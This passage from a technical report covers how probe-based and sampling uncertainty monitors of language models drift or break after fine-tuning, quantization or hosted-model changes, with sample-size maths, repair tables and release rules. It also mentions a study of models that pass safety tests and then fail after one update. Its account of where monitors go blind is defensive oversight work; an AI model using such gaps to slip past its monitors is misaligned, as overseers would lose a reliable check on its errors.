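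The closest test on a confidence signal comes from Tan and colleagues, who mapped post-trained models' final hidden states to those of their base models. They passed the result through the base model's output head and read the probability of the answer's tokens. This gave an average ECE of 0.186, close to the 0.164 from running the whole base model. For Olmo 2 7B on TriviaQA, it worked after every training stage:

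| Training stage | ECE, model's own probabilities | ECE, after mapping |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.163 | 0.058 |
| DPO | 0.196 | 0.027 |
| RLVR | 0.212 | 0.031 |

A linear map can therefore recover a better-calibrated confidence signal from a post-trained model. However, the experiment measured calibration and did not test how well an aligned correctness probe would rank the new model's answers.

### Describing inputs by their angles to anchors

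Alignment has to match the two models' hidden states number by number. Bakker and Louizos avoid this in *Relative Representations* by describing each input by how it relates to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For an input $x$, let $g(x)$ be its hidden states from all layers joined into one long vector. With $k$ anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the probe reads $k$ angles:

$$r_j(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_j)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_j)\|}$$

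If an update rotated every hidden state in the same way, the angles between them would stay the same. The number of angles also depends only on the number of anchors, so the same probe can run on models with different widths and depths. Moving it to a new architecture takes one pass over the anchors and no labels. However, this works only if the probe was trained on angles, and existing ordinary probes were not.

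In the experiment most relevant to uncertainty monitors, probes read the first 128 tokens of a model's solution to a mathematics problem and predicted whether its final answer would be correct. Each probe used 300 anchors and 2,000 labelled training problems. Bakker and Louizos treated each of four models in turn as the new one and chose among probes from the other three without using the new model's labels. They then tried the method on a fifth model, GPT-OSS-20B.

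| New model | Ordinary probe trained on it, AUROC | Anchored probe trained on it, AUROC | Anchored probe from another model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 0.787 | 0.524 |

On the four models, the transferred probe matched an ordinary probe trained on the new model's own answers. Some of this success may come from problem difficulty, because problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. A text-only control would measure how much of the success comes from difficulty.

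The transferred probe performed close to chance on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model worked well, so the information was present but the old probe could not detect it. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in the mathematics tests that sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, and Bakker and Louizos could not tell whether this caused the failure. The monitor's owner would have found the failure only by grading some of the new model's answers.

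The study's trivia probes predict which option is correct, not whether the model chose it. Their results look stronger. On two-option questions from MMLU, transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.962, the same as probes trained on the new model. An owner could flag answers that differ from the probe's prediction, but the AUROC does not measure how well this would catch errors.

Anchored probes also lost less AUROC after small fine-tunes when they combined layers. If an update keeps the architecture, the owner can keep the anchors' old hidden states, because recomputing them on the updated model gave no consistent benefit and sometimes made the probes worse. On Qwen2.5-3B, after LoRA training on 512 examples, recomputing them increased the average AUROC loss from 3.6 to 6.5 points.

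Other systems learn to translate between models. ACT-ViT (Bar-Shalom et al., 2025) detects hallucinations with one shared network, trained on labelled activations from several language models. According to Bakker and Louizos, each language model has its own linear adapter, which converts its activations into a form the shared network can use. The owner must train an adapter for each new model, whereas anchors require no training on the new model. A learned adapter can in principle correct differences that change the angles, but the owner must also validate it.

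### Refitting the probe or replacing the signal

Refitting the monitor on the new model's graded answers fixes both drift and outdated labels. It also lets the owner choose a new layer, and it works even when the architecture has changed. The main difficulty is collecting enough errors. If the new model is right 90% of the time, 256 graded answers contain about 26 errors, and collecting 100 errors takes about 1,000 answers. The owner also needs to keep some answers out of training to set the threshold and measure AUROC.

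Agreement between sampled answers can replace most of the labels. Zollo and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the end of a response to predict whether other samples would give the same answer. The table shows averages over the same 36 combinations.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Probe trained on agreement, using up to five answers per question | 0.084 | 0.708 |
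| The same, reading a separate model's activations | 0.083 | 0.705 |
| Probe trained on 400 graded answers | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Agreement among 100 samples for every question in use | 0.090 | 0.836 |

Training a new probe improved the ranking, which the rescaling methods did not. The probe trained on agreement between samples came within 0.024 of the one trained on correctness, but it misses errors that the samples repeat.

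The third row of the table suggests a way to avoid drift. The probe used activations from a separate model, Gemma 3 4B, which was given the question and response, instead of activations from the model that wrote the answer. Performance was almost the same, so most of what these probes learned was available from the text. A monitor that reads a fixed outside model keeps the same features after every update, but it still needs new labels or agreement data because the updated model makes different mistakes.

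If refitting fails even with more labels and other layers, the owner has to use a different signal. Sampling several answers gave the best ranking in the table but took 100 times as much compute as a single answer. Asking the model for its confidence while presenting the answer as the user's takes less compute, and it improved calibration for most of the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. A developer who controls training can also reward calibrated confidence directly.

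### Which repair to try first

| Symptom on the new model | Likely failure | First repair | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC is steady but the false-alarm rate has changed | Score shift | Reset the threshold | Graded answers, mostly correct ones |
| AUROC is steady but ECE has risen | Stretched or shifted confidence | Fit a temperature or logistic correction | Graded answers, or unlabelled questions and a base model |
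| A frozen probe for a property of the prompt has a lower AUROC, but a refitted one works | Drift | Align the activations | The same unlabelled prompts run through both models |
| A frozen correctness probe has a lower AUROC, but a refitted one works | Drift, perhaps with changed answers | Keep the refitted probe | Graded answers with enough errors |
| Both probes do badly when graded with the old model's labels | Outdated labels | Regrade and measure again | Graded answers from the new model |
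| The old probe cannot run because the architecture has changed | Incompatible activations | Refit, or transfer an anchored probe and test it | Graded answers; for transfer, also the anchors |
| Both probes do badly on new labels, even with more data and other layers | Possible erasure | Replace the signal | Several samples per question, or a different monitor |
| A sampling monitor misses errors that the model repeats | Loss of variety in wrong answers | Train a probe on correctness | Graded answers that include repeated errors |

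## How much checking each update needs

A monitor needs a full re-validation after the model is trained further, but usually only a spot check after quantization alone. Most of the effort goes into grading answers. A full re-validation takes at least 2,000 graded answers if the model is wrong 10% of the time, and can take several times as many if the model is more accurate. Official rules and published accounts of production monitors leave most of these decisions to the monitor's owner.

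### What to record before the update

Once the old model is gone, nobody can measure how well the monitor worked on it. Before each update, the owner should save:

- graded answers with the monitor's scores, the alarm threshold, and the resulting false-alarm rate, share of wrong answers caught and AUROC
- the settings behind those figures, including the chat template, decoding settings, numerical precision, grader, layer and token position
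- hidden states for a fixed set of unlabelled prompts, which alignment needs
- the score of the text-only control

The hidden states take little space. In Qwen2.5-7B, the state at one layer is 3,584 numbers of two bytes each, so 5,000 prompts fill about 36 megabytes per layer, or one gigabyte for all 28 layers.

The owner should also set limits before the test, for example a false-alarm rate of at most 7% and at least 55% of wrong answers caught. An owner who sets them afterward may be tempted to accept whatever the new model achieved.

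### Which updates call for a full re-validation

Duan advises re-validating by default after any training that changes the weights, however small, and spot-checking quantized models rather than exempting them. This advice is based on probes for properties of the prompt, not for correctness, so an owner should run the full procedure on their first quantized release. If it finds no damage, a spot check is reasonable for later releases in the same format.

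In a spot check, the owner replays the saved answers through the new model and grades about 500 fresh answers, enough to roughly estimate the false-alarm rate. A full re-validation uses enough fresh answers to detect any loss that would matter.

| Change | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization only | Spot check that includes many uncertain answers | Scores usually move little, but answers near the threshold can flip |
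| Merging an adapter already in use | Spot check | The model computes the same thing apart from rounding |
| New adapter, even after brief training | Full | Frozen probes often fail |
| New SFT, preference-training or RLVR stage | Full | Confidence and the set of wrong answers can both change |
| Student with a different architecture | New monitor, then full | The old probe cannot run or has no meaning |
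| New chat template, system prompt or decoding settings | Spot check, then full if scores move | Scores can shift even if the weights stay the same |
| Unexplained change in a hosted model | Full | The cause could be any of the above |

### How many graded answers a full re-validation takes

To estimate a false-alarm rate $f$ to within a margin $m$ at 95% confidence, the owner needs about this many correct answers:

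$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, f(1-f)}{m^2}$$

For a rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, $n$ is 1,825 correct answers. A model that errs 10% of the time has to produce about 2,030 answers to get that many correct ones, and about 200 will be wrong.

The precision of AUROC depends on the numbers of both correct answers, $n_c$, and wrong answers, $n_w$. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the standard error is about

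$$\sqrt{k\left(\frac{1}{n_c}+\frac{1}{n_w}\right)}$$

where $k$ is 0.035 at an AUROC of 0.85 and 0.047 at 0.80. With 150 correct and 150 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.85, the standard error is 0.022 and the 95% margin is about 0.04, so a drop of 0.05 is barely visible. If the old AUROC comes from an equally small sample, a real fall from 0.85 to 0.80 would be statistically significant only about a third of the time.

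When errors are rare, $1/n_w$ dominates the formula, so extra correct answers add little. More accurate models need more labels to yield the same number of errors.

| Model's error rate | Answers needed for the false-alarm rate, within 1 point | Wrong answers among them | Margin on the share of wrong answers caught | Answers needed per version to detect a fall in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
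| 30% | 2,610 | 780 | 3 points | 1,230 |
| 10% | 2,030 | 200 | 7 points | 2,870 |
| 5% | 1,920 | 96 | 10 points | 5,440 |
| 2% | 1,860 | 37 | 15 points | 13,200 |

The margins apply to a monitor that catches 64% of wrong answers, as in the earlier worked example. The last column applies when the two versions have separate samples and the test has an 80% chance of detecting the fall. An update that cuts the error rate from 10% to 5% nearly doubles the grading needed for that test.

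Measuring false alarms takes less grading if the owner grades flagged answers first. In the worked example with a 10% error rate, the monitor flags 1,090 of every 10,000 answers, 450 of them correct and 640 wrong. The owner can run the monitor on 10,000 new unlabeled answers, then grade 400 of the flagged ones to estimate what share of the alarms are false. From that share and a rough error rate, the owner can calculate the false-alarm rate to within about 0.7 percentage points.

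It does not show how many wrong answers the monitor misses. Only 4% of unflagged answers are wrong, so finding 100 wrong ones requires grading about 2,500 unflagged answers.

### Why testing the same questions helps less

Testing both versions on the same questions normally makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard sample affects both results in the same way. If the two AUROC estimates have standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the standard error of their difference is

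$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2}$$

If each version is tested on 150 correct and 150 wrong answers, and the AUROCs are 0.85 and 0.80, the standard error of the difference is 0.033 when the two estimates are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.015, and the drop of 0.05 is more than three times that size.

Pairing the questions in this way helps less with an uncertainty monitor, because the update changes some of the labels. Suppose each version gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 50 of those questions are the same for both. Only 10% of the labels have changed, but half of each version's wrong answers are to questions the other version got right. The small number of wrong answers limits the precision of AUROC, so the correlation between the two AUROC estimates could fall a lot. At a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference is 0.028,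 and a drop of 0.05 is again hard to tell from chance.

The owner could compare only the questions whose labels stayed the same, but this would leave out the answers that the update changed. Replaying old answers is a sensitive test for drift because it compares the same answers before and after the update.

### Predicting which monitors will fail

An owner with many monitors may have to choose which to check first. Duan trained a predictor to estimate how much AUROC each frozen probe would lose. Its inputs were all available before testing the updated model, and included the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart its two classes were.

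Duan compared the predictor with lookups of average losses, such as the average for the same update and layer. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance.

| What the predictor had not seen | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.09 |
| The monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.05 |
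| The model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.03 |
| The whole family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.14 |

The gain on unseen models was below the 0.05 margin that Duan had set in advance. The study covered only two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and rank the losses in the other. The smaller gains may also be partly due to selection, because Duan took the best result from several learning methods and sets of inputs.

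The predictor is still useful for deciding which cells to check first. By checking the 30% of test cells with the highest predicted risk, Duan found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than with the alternatives. Past failures are a simpler guide, since about three-quarters of the cells that failed under either QLoRA or LoRA failed under both.

Duan describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification". When the predictor used all its inputs, its average error was 0.024, about half the loss that counts as damage, so a monitor with a predicted loss of 0.03 might be fine or might need repair. The inputs also don't indicate how many answers an update will change from right to wrong.

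Passing tests before an update is not enough either. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that good results on tests of a model's outputs guarantee nothing about its behaviour after further training. They demonstrated this with models that passed standard tests of privacy, jailbreak resistance and honesty, then failed badly after a single harmless update. This shows that such failures are possible, but not how often ordinary updates cause them.

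### The order of tests

The cheapest tests should come first, so that an obvious failure appears before anyone grades answers.

1. Check that the chat template, tokenizer, layer, decoding settings and grader match the saved record.
2. Run the monitor on the new model's answers to the saved prompts and compare the share it flags.
3. Replay the old graded answers through the new model to look for drift.
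4. Grade new answers and measure the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong answers caught and AUROC. For a sampling monitor, also count the wrong answers that the model repeats every time.
5. Repair the monitor if necessary, then measure it again on answers that played no part in the repair.
6. Run the text-only control, and check each important subject separately.

Changes in the flag rate can reveal many problems without labels. In the worked example with 10% of answers wrong, the monitor flags 11% of answers before the update. After the update, it flags 32% if every score rises by 1, 3% if every score falls by 1, and 16% if the direction turns by 60 degrees. But a steady flag rate does not prove that the monitor works, because extra false alarms can offset missed errors.

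### When to release, fall back or withdraw

The owner should compare the whole confidence interval with the limits, not just the measured value. The limits suggested earlier are at most 7% false alarms and at least 55% of wrong answers caught. With 2,030 answers from a model that errs 10% of the time, a measured false-alarm rate of 5% has an interval of 4% to 6%, and a measured catch rate of 64% has an interval of 57% to 71%. Both intervals are entirely within the limits, so the update can go ahead.

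With 1,860 answers from a model that is wrong 2% of the time, the interval around the same 64% runs from about 49% to 79%. The monitor may be just as good, but the owner needs more wrong answers to show it.

If the monitor fails, or there is too little evidence to judge it, the safest fallback is to keep the old model and its monitor in service. Failing that, a person or a second model can check the new model's answers. If neither can handle the volume and the system acts on answers automatically, the owner should withdraw the new model from that use.

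*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind design that uses a language model as a fallback for a probe. The design sets two thresholds. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and the language model decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. After an update, the monitor's owner could widen the middle band until the probe has been re-validated. An outdated probe can also be wrong when its score is very low or very high, so the owner should check a random sample of those cases too.

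### What production teams document

Kramár and colleagues studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error, with weights of 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions. Owners of uncertainty monitors could set thresholds the same way, weighting false alarms and missed errors by how much harm each does.

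Their test data also show why each type of traffic needs its own sample. The selected probe had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on 33,132 ordinary short prompts, with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, and 1.2% on 812 very long prompts, with a margin of about 0.8 points. A simple linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those in long ones, so testing it only on short prompts would have greatly underestimated its miss rate on long ones.

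These experiments varied the prompts but not the model, so they don't show how well a probe works after a Gemini update or when it needs retraining.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares probes for harmful content at thresholds that refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Checking that rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 15,350 harmless conversations, which are easy to collect because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. Test data for an uncertainty monitor is harder to collect because someone has to establish which answers are correct.

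### What official rules require

The most detailed official guidance on changed models is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. It covers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which its drafters expected to number about 5 to 15. Developers can also comply with the underlying law in other ways. Enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

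Developers that sign the code agree to run lighter evaluations at set trigger points, such as stages of development. If a deliberate change, such as further post-training, materially undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable, they must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the change. If the risks are unacceptable, they must add safeguards and restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. For their most capable models, they must also update their risk report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

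The code lists monitoring of inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard, and under the code, developers should allow for safeguards that fail. A developer whose safety case depends on a monitor therefore has good reason to re-validate the monitor after an update. But the code sets no accuracy standard for monitors. It mentions large enough samples and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation but gives no numbers. It also covers only large-scale dangers, so it doesn't apply to most monitors for ordinary wrong answers.

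These rules are meant for models that change in separate steps. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models that would keep learning while they serve users. Such a model would have no fixed version to re-validate. The article proposes logs of what the model has learned and limits on how far it may drift before a new evaluation starts, but it does not describe either idea as fully developed.

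### Hosted models that change without notice

A company that uses a model through a provider's interface usually cannot read the model's hidden states, so its monitor has to rely on token probabilities or sampled answers. The company may also not know when the model has changed.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each model the letter "x", requested a single token and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log-probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages over 24 hours.

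Researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two others did not reply, so the researchers could not confirm what had happened.

Hourly checks of this kind would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the reachable models hosted on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. LoRA updates were harder to detect than full fine-tuning with the same number of steps, because they changed the weights much less.

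When log-probabilities are unavailable, the output text can still reveal a change in the model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost tied. If two such tokens have equal logits and a small update puts one of them 0.05 ahead, its probability rises from 50% to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01. At the lower temperature, an output that used to vary between the two tokens becomes almost constant.

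To find such prompts, they send random short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keep those whose outputs differ. They then sample each chosen prompt 50 times and compare later outputs with those samples. In daily checks of 53 hosted models over 23 days, they found eight lasting changes. According to a public changelog, one of these occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a model with 14 billion.

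A daily test at the 5% significance level would also raise about 18 false alerts a year on a model that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by accumulating evidence over successive tests. Its system compares a model's outputs on a fixed set of prompts. These prompts remain usable after the model changes, whereas nearly tied prompts may have to be found again. In controlled tests, the system detected changes to the model version, the quantization and the software that runs the model.

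For a model with public weights, the owner can also compare the hosted version with a copy run locally, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. That check can reveal a quantized or fine-tuned substitute that was already in place when monitoring began, which a comparison over time would miss.

None of these methods measures whether an uncertainty monitor still works. A change in server software can trigger an alert without affecting the monitor, and a test that reads only the first token can miss a change later in the answer. The owner should therefore compare flag rates and grade new answers after an alert, and should grade a small sample at regular intervals even without one.
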